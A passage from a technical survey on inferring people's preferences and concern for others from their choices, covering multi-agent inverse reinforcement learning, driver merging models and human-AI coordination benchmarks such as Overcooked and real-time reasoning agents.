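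There are other reasons not to transfer the estimates directly. One point was worth one cent, and only one randomly chosen game counted towards the bonus, so a ten-point mistake cost about half a cent on average. People may choose more carefully when a crash is possible. The analysis also compared games rather than people, and 20 choices are too few to estimate one person's *b* precisely. Zhu and colleagues warn that outcomes and other people's intentions are often ambiguous in real life, which makes a payoff matrix an incomplete description. Their index also can't be computed for a merge until someone has represented it as a payoff matrix.

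A researcher who wants to calibrate a human model for a target setting can reduce these problems as follows.

1. Use calibration tasks with the same time limits, number of options and visibility as the target setting, and with stakes that people care about.
2. Estimate *b* separately for easy and difficult decisions, and for each person if there are enough choices.
3. Repeat the inference with the lowest and highest plausible *b* for each kind of decision, and keep every reward function that fits.
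4. Check whether all of these reward functions recommend the same action. If they don't, ask the person or observe her in a situation where they predict different behaviour.
5. Predict her choices in a condition that played no part in the calibration, and compare the predictions with what she does.

### People who are still learning what they want

All of this assumes that the person already knows what she likes. A worker in her first week beside robots may try several ways of passing them before settling on one, and her early choices will be a poor guide to her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. An observer sees which films she picks but not how much she enjoys them.

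The results depend on how the person learns. Suppose first that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average amount she loses by not choosing her favourite falls towards zero over time. The observer can then predict her best option well by assuming that it is whatever she chose last, but can't be certain of anything more. If she watches only thrillers, she may find comedies unbearable or enjoy them just as much, and no method can tell these cases apart however long it runs.

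Inference works better if she keeps making noisy choices while her estimates of her own enjoyment approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the size of her preferences from how often she has chosen each option. With two options, their method reduces to the formula from the worker's example, so it also requires a value for *b*. Suppose she picks thrillers and comedies equally often for the first 100 films, and then picks thrillers 73% of the time for the next 900. If *b* is 1, the inferred gap is zero after 100 films and about 0.88 after 1,000, still short of the true value of 1. The estimate would approach the true value faster if the observer dropped the early choices, provided the observer can tell when she stopped exploring.

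The guarantee is weak when she rarely chooses one of the options, and it has been proved for only some measures of error and conjectured for others. The work is theoretical, with no human data. It also assumes her true preferences are fixed from the start, so it doesn't cover a worker who comes to like the robots' routes because she has got used to them.

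## Inferring preferences when the players respond to one another

When a worker walks through an empty warehouse, an observer can explain her route by her preferences and her skill at acting on them. Once robots share the aisles, her route also depends on what she expects them to do. If she stops at a crossing, she may be letting a robot go first out of consideration, or she may doubt that it will stop. The observer can't see her beliefs about the robots, so they are another unknown in addition to her preferences and skill.

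### The same choice under two beliefs

Suppose someone plays the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and values each of her partner's points *w* times as much as one of her own. If *w* is 0, she is selfish, and if it is 1, she cares equally about both payoffs. The table shows how much she values each outcome.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
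| She defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |
| Cooperating is better if | *w* > 2/3 | *w* > 1/4 |

Cooperating with a defector lowers her payoff by 1 point and raises her partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers hers by 2 and raises her partner's by 3. An observer who sees her cooperate can therefore conclude only that *w* is above 1/4 if she expected defection, but that it is above 2/3 if she expected cooperation.

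If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is better when *w* is above (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*). With a *w* of 0.5, she cooperates when *q* is below 2/3 and defects when it is above. A switch from cooperation to defection could therefore mean that she now thinks her partner is more likely to cooperate, even though she cares about the partner as much as before. The *w* inferred from the noisy-choice model also depends on what she expects. If she cooperates 60% of the time and *b* is 1, the model gives a *w* of about 0.80 if she is sure her partner will cooperate and 0.35 if she is sure her partner will defect.

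Researchers can ask players what they expect their partner to do, as Karpus and colleagues did, or have the partner move first and show the player that move. The second method can also reveal players whose choices no single value of *w* can explain. Someone who cooperates after seeing cooperation and defects after seeing defection would need a *w* both above 2/3 and below 1/4. This kind of reciprocity is common, so a single number for concern about others will often be too simple.

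In real time, players' choices also depend on how they expect their partners to react. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, most students cooperated until the last second or two. The threat of a fast reply explains this even with *w* at 0. A player who ignored reactions would need a *w* above 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the payoffs, to cooperate with a cooperator. An observer who treated each moment as a separate game would therefore conclude that most students cared a great deal about their partners until the last second or two and then stopped caring.

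### Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward functions of several players together. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Record the states and every player's actions, and estimate each player's policy from them.
2. Describe how joint actions move the world from state to state.
3. Assume a model of joint play, often that the policies form a Nash equilibrium.
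4. Keep every set of reward functions, one per player, under which the estimated policies fit that model.

An observer who assumes the players are in equilibrium can fill in their missing beliefs, because each player in an equilibrium responds to what the others actually do. Many reward functions can still fit the observed behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a stag hunt in which the observer only sees both players hunt the stag. For this to be a Nash equilibrium, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag must do at least as well with the stag as with the hare, but the payoffs when the partner hunts the hare can be anything.

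The table compares the earlier stag hunt with two games that Freihaut and Ramponi give as examples. All three fit the record equally well.

| Payoff to a hunter | Stag, partner hunts stag | Hare, partner hunts stag | Stag, partner hunts hare | Hare, partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Game A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Game B | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 |

In game A, hunting the stag is best whatever the partner does, so there is no dilemma. Game B has extra equilibria in which one player hunts the stag and the other hunts the hare. A machine that relied on either game would predict that a hunter keeps chasing the stag after her partner gives up, but under the original payoffs she would switch to the hare.

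Many reward functions also fit the behaviour of a person acting alone, but all her best policies are worth the same to her. In a game, equilibria can differ in value, and inferring the wrong reward function can make the players seem to be in a different kind of game. For example, an observer who only sees the driver at the merge give way to cars that press on learns that she prefers giving way to a collision, but not whether she would rather go first.

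Players can also be stuck in an equilibrium that none of them likes, for example when two hunters both go for hares because each expects the other to. An observer who assumes that players reach the best available equilibrium will wrongly conclude that they prefer hares. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred reward functions to fit every equilibrium of the true game. That would rule out many wrong answers, but an observer normally sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable for Markov games in general.

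### What noisy play adds

Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses noisily and responds to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. The formula is the noisy-choice model with each action's value averaged over the other players' actions. They say that this gives the game a single equilibrium, which would remove the uncertainty about which one the players are in.

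For the stag hunt, that is true only with enough noise. With the payoffs in their example (3 each for a shared stag, 1 each if both hunt hares and 0 otherwise), there is one equilibrium when *b* is 1. When *b* is 4, there are three, in which each player hunts the stag about 3%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. So an observer of careful players still has to work out which equilibrium they are in.

Noisy play does reveal more than a record in which nobody ever deviates, but not enough to identify the rewards. Let *x* be what a hunter gains by choosing the stag over the hare when her partner hunts the stag, and *y* what she gains when her partner hunts the hare. If the partner hunts the stag 90% of the time and she does so 73% of the time, then with *b* at 1,

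0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 1.

She might gain 1 from choosing the stag whatever her partner hunts, or she might gain 1.44 if her partner hunts the stag and lose 3 if her partner hunts the hare. Only the second set of payoffs makes the game a stag hunt. With a new partner who hunted the stag half the time, she would hunt it 73% of the time under the first set and about 31% under the second. Watching her with both partners would therefore show which payoffs she has, provided that *b* stayed the same.

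Freihaut and Ramponi show that the rewards can be identified up to a constant under stronger assumptions. These are that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that each reward is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the other's. A merge meets neither condition, because both drivers lose in a crash, and how much a driver loses by pressing on depends on whether the other driver presses on too.

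The amount of data needed can also grow quickly. Their bound on the number of samples includes the number of joint actions as a factor. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, and five such players have 100,000. For two players in a noisy equilibrium, the bound also rises sixteenfold if the rarest action becomes half as common. These are upper limits, so an easy problem may need far less data. But near-collisions are rare on the road and matter a great deal for working out what drivers want.

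### Players who are not in equilibrium

People often don't play an equilibrium, as Zhu and colleagues showed with one-shot games. Even after many games, players in Bigoni and colleagues' continuous games were still changing the time at which they defected.

A player's wrong beliefs about her partner can mislead the observer. Suppose a player with a *w* of 0.5 cooperates because she expects her partner to defect, but the partner always cooperates. An observer who assumes equilibrium takes her to know this, and so infers a *w* above 2/3. More data from the same period would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

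Freihaut and Ramponi measure the distance from equilibrium by the most any player could gain by changing only their own policy. This gap is zero in a Nash equilibrium, but computing it requires the rewards that the observer is trying to infer. A researcher can instead repeat the inference with measured beliefs, or several plausible ones, and see how much the inferred preferences change.

### Testing for coordination first

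Multi-agent IRL usually assumes that the players are coordinating in some way or have reached an equilibrium. Krishnamurthy describes ways to test this assumption before inferring anyone's preferences. The tests extend Afriat's theorem from one shopper to a group. The researcher varies prices, or something else that makes the options easier or harder to obtain, and records what the group chooses.

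A group coordinates in this sense if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities within its total budget. The weights represent bargaining power and can change between occasions. The data pass the test if the group's purchases can be divided among its members so that each member's share passes the test for a single person.

The shopper who bought three pears when pears were more expensive and three apples when apples were more expensive failed the single-person test. A couple who made the same purchases would pass, because one of them might love pears and the other apples, and each might have eaten nearly all of their favourite. But if the researcher knew that each had eaten at least one pear and at least one apple, the couple would fail however the rest of the fruit was divided. Even partial records of who ate what can therefore make the test much stricter.

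Krishnamurthy also gives a test for Nash equilibrium in concave potential games. In these games, a single function rises whenever a player gains by changing their own action. Some congestion problems, in which players compete for the same resources, have this form. With this restriction, data can fail the test. Krishnamurthy warns that for games in general, the conditions may always be satisfied, in which case passing would not be evidence of equilibrium.

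One mistaken choice can make a whole record fail the test, so a statistical version for noisy data limits how often the test wrongly rejects a player who does maximise utility. A simpler check is to find the largest share of the choices that passes on its own. Krishnamurthy's examples are radars, drones and sensors. People are likely to make more mistakes than these, and the noise in their choices would be harder to specify in advance.

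### Separating altruism from other goals

Even players who respond sensibly to one another may do so for different reasons. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what each player wants personally from how much the player cares about the others. In a group of *n*, they write player *i*'s reward as

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × (the others' total intrinsic reward)/(*n* − 1),

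where *r*ᵢ is the player's own intrinsic reward. With two players, *w*ᵢ has the same meaning as *w* in the prisoner's dilemma. It can also be negative, and a player with a *w* of −1 values harming the others as much as personal gain.

They prove that watching a single group generally isn't enough to identify the players' intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, because rewards that differ by potential shaping produce the same behaviour. If each player appears in two groups whose other members make that player's surroundings behave differently enough, the observer can identify altruism exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes a noisy equilibrium with a known *b*.

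Changing a player's partner helps us infer the player's preferences. For example, a chef who keeps blocking the cooking pot may like standing there, or she may want to thwart a colleague who cares about cooking. If she is paired with a colleague who doesn't care about cooking, she no longer has a spiteful reason to block the pot. If she still blocks it, she probably likes standing there.

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two methods for inferring players' reward functions. The equilibrium method assumes that the players are in a noisy equilibrium. The two-step method estimates their policies and then favours reward functions under which those policies are close to a good noisy response, so it can allow for players who are somewhat out of equilibrium.

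They first tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and three players drawn from a pool of four. An error of 1 means an estimate is no better than a random guess. The two-step method's error for altruism was 0.024 with data from all four possible groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. The equilibrium method's errors were 0.040 and 0.059, so the extra groups made little difference in these games. The equilibrium method was much less reliable in games with four players.

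Their other test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The chefs valued cooking, delivering or both, and all were selfish or slightly spiteful, with a *w* between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to various levels. The last column of the table compares the remaining chef's results with those from an AI partner that knew the true rewards.

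| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs observed | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair observed | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one pair observed | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the AI partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner had the wrong idea of what the chef wanted. Increasing a machine's concern for others can therefore hinder them if the machine misjudges what they want.

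All the evidence comes from simulated agents that behave as the model assumes. They were in a noisy equilibrium, so the experiments don't show how well the two-step method works for players who aren't. The model also assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. But strangers merging in traffic don't know each other's goals, and the experiments on machine partners suggest that many people would have a different *w* for a person and a machine. Changing partners could then change *w*, so the comparison between groups would no longer isolate it.

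### Learning while taking part

So far the observer has stood outside the game, but an automated car has to learn about the other driver while its own movements influence her. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that plays with another agent, called the expert. The learner finds out how much reward it receives but doesn't know the expert's rewards.

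Their algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner adjusts its estimate of the expert's rewards to fit the expert's behaviour in their latest interactions. In the outer loop, it changes its own policy to earn more reward, given that estimate. It then interacts with the expert again, because the expert may respond differently to the new policy.

Mao and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. The table gives the learner's total reward. The benchmark had access to both players' true rewards, and passive IRL used a fixed set of demonstrations.

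| Environment | Benchmark | Interactive IRL | Shared reward assumed | Passive IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft combat | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Human–robot navigation | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

Interactive IRL came within 5% of the benchmark in all four. In the deception game, two agents hide a target from an adversary. Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the inferred rewards and then scored them with the true ones, so a method that infers the adversary's rewards wrongly can make the adversary play badly and raise the learner's score. The other methods scored above the benchmark in this game, and under passive IRL the adversary's own reward fell from −18.91 to −22.19. The useful measure is therefore how close a method comes to the benchmark, and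 by that measure a score of 13.09 is a failure.

These results show that an agent can learn about a partner while influencing it, at least when the partner has fixed rewards and pursues them well. The "human" in the navigation task was simulated too. A real driver might notice that the car is learning from her. She could then refuse to give way in the first few encounters to teach the car that she never does, and the car would mistake this strategy for a preference.

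### When the machine shares the person's reward

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 as a game in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine does well by learning what she wants and helping her get it. She may also gain by teaching it, for example by exaggerating her reach for a parcel so that a robot can see which one she means.

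The approach works even if the person cares only about herself, because the machine adopts her goals. This makes it suitable for a robot whose only job is to assist one worker. The approach depends on several assumptions that can fail in other settings.

- The machine should serve this person alone. An automated car also has a passenger, and if it adopted the other driver's reward it would let her go first whenever she wanted to. A robot that works with a whole crew needs some way to weigh its members' conflicting goals.
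- The person knows what she wants. A worker in her first week beside robots may still be finding out.
- The machine has a good model of how she acts, including whether she is trying to teach it. If it wrongly thinks that she is, it may read a message into an accidental movement.

Mao and colleagues' comparison gives an idea of how much worse the players do when a method wrongly assumes they share a reward. Their "shared reward" method performed about as well as the benchmark in StarCraft, where the two players did have the same reward. In the navigation task, where their rewards differed, the robot's total was −54.20, compared with −20.22 for the benchmark, and the simulated human's was −38.09, compared with −12.98. Mao and colleagues used a later algorithm from the same family and deliberately applied it where its main assumption was false, so these results are evidence about the assumption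 and not a test of the 2016 theory.

### Inferring a driver's concern for others

At the motorway merge, the automated car and the driver have different goals, so the car needs to estimate how much she cares about other road users. Psychologists call how much a person cares about herself relative to others social value orientation, and have measured it with simple games in which people divide resources. *RACE-SM* (2024), on training automated cars to merge, describes it as an angle on a graph with one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. At 0° a person is selfish, and at 45° she values both payoffs equally. Between these angles, *w* is the tangent of the angle, so the prisoner's dilemma thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to about 14° and 34°.

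Beliefs about what the other person will do next matter when driving, but not when dividing money with a recipient who has no say. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' social value orientation from how they drove. They modelled motorway merges and unprotected left turns as games in which each driver makes the best response to the others. Their program used the estimates to predict human drivers' paths and plan the automated car's own. A 2024 patent with the same title describes solving the driving game for a Nash equilibrium.

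The team reported that including social value orientation cut prediction error by 25%, validated on 92 merges by human drivers, in a statement quoted by the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Alyssa Pierson, one of the researchers, says in TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality* that being able to estimate social value orientation from motion instead of in a laboratory will be important far beyond driving.

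The 25% gain is good evidence that drivers differ in a way that helps predict their movements, but weaker evidence that they differ in concern for others, because an extra number for each driver could also capture differences in caution or beliefs.

An invented example shows how much the beliefs matter. Giving way costs the driver 2 points and saves the car 4. If both press on, each loses 20. Let *p* be the chance, in her view, that the car will press on if she does. Giving way is then better for her when

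20*p* − 2 + *w*(4 + 16*p*) > 0.

If the driver is certain that the car will yield, she gives way only if *w* is above 0.5. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that it will press on, a *w* of about 0.21 is enough. If she puts that chance above 10%, she gives way even if she is selfish. An observer who sees her slow down would need to know her estimate of that chance to within a few percentage points to infer much about her concern for the car.

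Later work on merging describes each driver with more than one hidden quantity. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses a set of weights for the driver's personal goals and a separate parameter for cooperativeness. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) explains the reason for separating them with an example of two drivers who have the same personal goals. When another car wants to merge, the egoistic driver keeps a constant speed, while the prosocial one may slow down or change lanes. This improves on a single number, but both quantities describe what the driver wants, so another part of the model has to represent the driver's beliefs.

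Real-time data can also create false confidence. Suppose a considerate driver is twice as likely as a selfish one to ease off when a car appears on the slip road. Seeing a driver ease off for a second should then double the odds that she is considerate. If a camera records ten frames in that second and the software treats them as ten independent choices, it will multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, although she made only one decision.

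Methods published in 2025 and 2026 by Villin and Dimitrakakis and by Mao and colleagues address parts of this problem, but their tests used simulated agents and can't show how well the methods would work on drivers. Researchers inferring concern for others from recorded merges can take the following precautions.

1. Estimate the driver's personal goals, such as her dislike of braking, from stretches of road where nobody needs her to give way. Keep them fixed when estimating *w*, and check whether her choices are noisier during a merge.
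2. Repeat the inference with several beliefs about what the other car will do, and report the full range of *w*. Drivers in a simulator can also stop at chosen moments and say what they expect.
3. Observe the same driver with several partners, including some who clearly yield and some who clearly don't. If *w* still changes with the partner once the model accounts for her beliefs, a single fixed value is the wrong model.
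4. Treat each manoeuvre as one observation, or model how closely successive movements depend on each other.
5. Predict merges by drivers who played no part in building the model. Use the start of each merge to estimate the driver's *w* and the rest to test the prediction. Compare the result with a model that gives each driver a number for caution instead. If both predict equally well, the data don't show that the driver cares about others.
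6. Compare the estimates with the same drivers' choices in a resource-division game, and test them separately with human-driven and automated cars, since people may treat the two differently.

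## Acting with people in real time

Even with a perfect estimate of what the driver at the merge wants, the automated car would still need a policy for how to drive. That policy has to work with drivers the car has never encountered, respond before the gap closes and stay safe when the estimate is uncertain. Researchers have studied the first two requirements in games that range from a single payoff matrix to a busy shared kitchen.

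### Early work, 2018 and 2019

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues tested a learning algorithm with people in repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and in a longer, more complex game in which two players take turns picking from nine shared blocks until each has three. The algorithm switched between ready-made strategies depending on its payoffs, and it could exchange short messages with its partner. Crandall and colleagues reported that it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with one another. But play in both games paused until each player chose, and the algorithm could learn its partner's habits over many meetings, whereas a car at a merge has one encounter that lasts a few seconds.

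A year later, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced a test without turns in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a small kitchen, put onions into pots and deliver the soup. Both cooks move at once and can block each other. Because they share the same reward, the game tests whether an agent can fit in with a partner, but not whether it would still cooperate if it could gain at the partner's expense.

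Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play, or practising with copies of themselves, did much worse with people than with those copies. Self-play had worked very well in games of pure conflict such as Go. The researchers explained that in a two-player game of this kind, an optimal strategy guarantees a player at least a certain result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only help. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. For example, two robots might meet in a warehouse aisle and score a point only if they keep to the same side, left or right. Robots that learn from copies of themselves may always keep left and score every time, but the same policy never scores with a competent worker who always keeps right.

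Their remedy was to train agents with a model of human play built from recordings. This helped and is still common, but recordings of people are expensive. Most later researchers have tried to prepare agents for people by using simulated partners.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar states?

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner not encountered in training. An easy way to measure it is cross-play, in which researchers train the same kind of agent several times from different random starting points and then pair agents from different runs. If the agents score much lower than they do in self-play, they have come to depend on partners that behave like them.

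*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) identifies two possible causes of such a fall. The partners may follow incompatible conventions, like the robot that keeps left and the worker who keeps right. Or their plans may be compatible, but one leaves a plate where the other has never seen one, and the other doesn't know what to do next.

To separate the two causes, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play that began from more varied states. They took these states from games between different agents, but never trained different agents together, so the agents couldn't develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores in five standard kitchens.

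| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states caused most of the failures, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. An agent can raise its score there by practising in more situations, without getting better at working out what its partner intends.

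The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, partly because self-play improved too. In both kitchens, cross-play with varied starting states came close to the self-play scores from ordinary training. However, those states came from games between the same agents that later met in cross-play, so the improvement might be smaller with completely new partners, such as people.

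A high cross-play score can also be misleading, because agents trained in the same way may share weaknesses. Ordinary agents' scores barely dropped in cross-play in Cramped Room. But when Gessler and colleagues tried the trained agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, the agents sometimes got stuck in that kitchen after a person left plates on several counters. These agents were different from those in the table, but their failure shows why a test should include behaviour that no trained partner would produce.

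The new version, OvercookedV2, hides some information from each cook and adds random events, so a cook may have to learn the recipe by watching the other. Gessler and colleagues report that practising in more states isn't enough in this version. Existing methods struggled most when partners had to agree on how to communicate during the game.

Anyone whose agent fails with new partners can run a similar check by restarting training from the states where it failed. If the failures stop, the agent needed more varied practice. If they continue, it probably needs a way to signal its plans or adapt to its partner.

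### Making useful practice partners

Practice partners need to behave differently from one another while still trying to do the task. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, first trained a model on games between simulated cooks, so that it could generate many styles of cooperative play. Their method, GOAT, then searches these styles for partners with whom the agent does badly and trains the agent with them. It looks for the highest regret:

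regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent.

Suppose an idle cook scores 0 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, which does all the work. A cook who always walks clockwise scores 200 with a copy and 60 with the agent. A search for the lowest score with the agent would pick the idle cook, from whom the agent can learn little, while a search for the highest regret would pick the clockwise cook, whose regret is 140 (200 − 60) rather than −40 (0 − 40). When Chaudhary and colleagues searched for low scores, they got partners such as one that stood still in a corner, and the trained agent did worse.

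Regret may be less useful for preparing an agent to work with beginners. A clumsy cook that scores 50 with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent has a regret of −10, so the search would skip this cook even if a more helpful agent could raise the pair's score to 120.

Chaudhary and colleagues began with a one-step matrix game that had several good combinations of choices. Several earlier methods found only some of these, while GOAT found them all and favoured those with higher payoffs. This showed that the method could discover different ways to cooperate, but it didn't show whether the agent could work with a stranger.

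In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary the agent's training partners by penalising them for approaching certain states. A simulated cook might lose points for using one part of the kitchen and have to learn another route. The agent then practises in the normal game, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. The method tends to avoid blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up an ingredient, because blocking them would produce useless partners.

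In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way scored 168 in cross-play. The score fell to 69 when they trained without the copies and 38 when they trained without the penalised partners. Kang and colleagues also used a task in which four agents must each reach a different goal, with 24 ways to assign the goals. Agents trained with each method scored above 940 when playing with copies of themselves. In cross-play, state blocking scored 957 and the next best method scored 236.

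*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CECP, a method that varies the surroundings as well as the partners. CECP trains partners in many randomly generated kitchens and keeps some half-trained versions to represent less skilled players. The agent practises with all of them in many kitchens and also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

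Zhang and colleagues tested it first in a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, an agent that had practised with varied goals but only with copies of itself scored about half as much as CECP's agent. Variety among partners isn't enough on its own either. Partners from an earlier method, CoMeDi, differed more in how they acted in the same state (an average of 0.43, against 0.30 for CECP's partners), yet CECP's agents did better in Overcooked.

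### Does the same method win with people?

All three teams tested their agents in Overcooked with human proxies, which are networks trained to imitate recorded human play, and then with people.

| Method | Result with human proxies | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | First in both kitchens | 40 people: level with the earlier method GAMMA in one kitchen, 38% ahead in the other |
| State blocking | First in all five kitchens | 40 people: first in all five kitchens |
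| CECP | First on average over five kitchens | 73 people: first over two kitchens |

Tests with human proxies had the same winner as tests with people in every comparison except one. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was clearly ahead of GAMMA with the proxy but not with people. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that both methods were close to the best possible score there. Even so, a team that relied on the proxy would have expected an improvement that people didn't experience.

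This agreement is less impressive than it looks because each team's own method won in tests that the team had chosen, and Kang and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each environment. No team compared its method with either of the other two, so the results don't show which of the three is best.

The order of the other methods is less certain. In Kang and colleagues' main cross-play comparison, an older method called FCP beat GAMMA in all four kitchens, for example by 107 to 74 in Counter Circuit, but Chaudhary and colleagues describe GAMMA as the previous best with people. The two teams may have trained the methods differently, so this doesn't prove that the cross-play order is wrong, but cross-play scores alone aren't enough to choose a runner-up.

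The proxies also represent very few people. Zhang and colleagues built each test proxy from only five recorded games, or three for one of the kitchens, all from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released. Kang and colleagues trained their proxies on recordings from the same source. A proxy that imitates old recordings can't show how people change their behaviour once they get to know a new partner.

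Tests with people can measure more than scores. Kang and colleagues counted collisions between people and agents per soup delivered, and their method had the fewest. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating than the alternatives. A robot that delivers slightly more parcels but keeps getting in people's way may be a poor choice for a warehouse.

### Responding in time

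The agents in these studies were small networks that can choose each move quickly. A language-model agent may reason for seconds or minutes before it moves. Slow reactions weaken the threat of retaliation that helps people cooperate in continuous time.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to measure how much thinking for too long harms an agent's performance. Its three games are Freeway (crossing a busy road), Snake (collecting food without crashing) and a version of Overcooked with a scripted partner. Each game moves on after the agent has had time to write a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces. If the agent hasn't decided by then, the game uses a default action.

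The study compared three kinds of agent, all built on DeepSeek models. A reactive agent gives a short answer at every step, while a planning agent reasons at length and then carries out several moves. AgileThinker runs both at once and lets the reactive part read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three games.

- When the time allowed fell from 32,000 tokens a step to 4,000, the planning agent's score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent's score stayed about the same.
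- When the games went from easy to hard, the reactive agent's score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50.

Combining fast and slow reasoning helped, but the games were extremely slow by human standards. In the Overcooked game that Wen and colleagues tested with a real clock, AgileThinker, which combines the two, scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for the reactive agent and 0 for the planning agent. That test allowed six minutes a step. At the 0.047 seconds per token they measured, a model takes about three minutes to write 4,000 tokens. If a step lasted a quarter of a second, it could write only about five.

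Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, used quarter-second steps in a harder version of Overcooked that involves making burgers. Their DPT-Agent doesn't wait for the language model before every move. It uses a set of rules to choose its next task and a simple program to work out the movements. In the background, the language model reviews the game, writes a description of the partner's habits, and uses both to adjust the rules.

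The table shows scores with scripted partners. It includes ReAct and Reflexion, two standard ways of getting a language model to reason before acting. Scores can be negative because missed orders lose points.

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner description | Full DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 7.0 | 33.5 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| o3-mini, medium | −10.0 | 4.8 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
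| o3-mini, high | −43.0 | −42.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671b) | 20.7 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 39.2 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 18.0 | 48.7 | 18.8 | 32.1 |
| Average of all 17 models and settings | 11.8 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

o3-mini did worse the more it reasoned with ReAct, but better with the fast rules and no partner description, though the differences there were less clear. So a ranking of models from untimed tests can be wrong for a real-time setting, and it can change again with the system built around the model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so this pattern is more useful now than the individual scores.

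Zhang and colleagues then had students play with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, and 68 students provided valid data. DPT-Agent averaged 111.5 points to ReAct's 99.0 in one kitchen, and 160.6 to 115.0 in the other. The standard errors were roughly 5 to 10 points, so the lead in the first kitchen could easily be chance, while the lead in the second is much more convincing. Adding the partner description raised the score by 8 to 9 points in each kitchen, which is also within the likely error.

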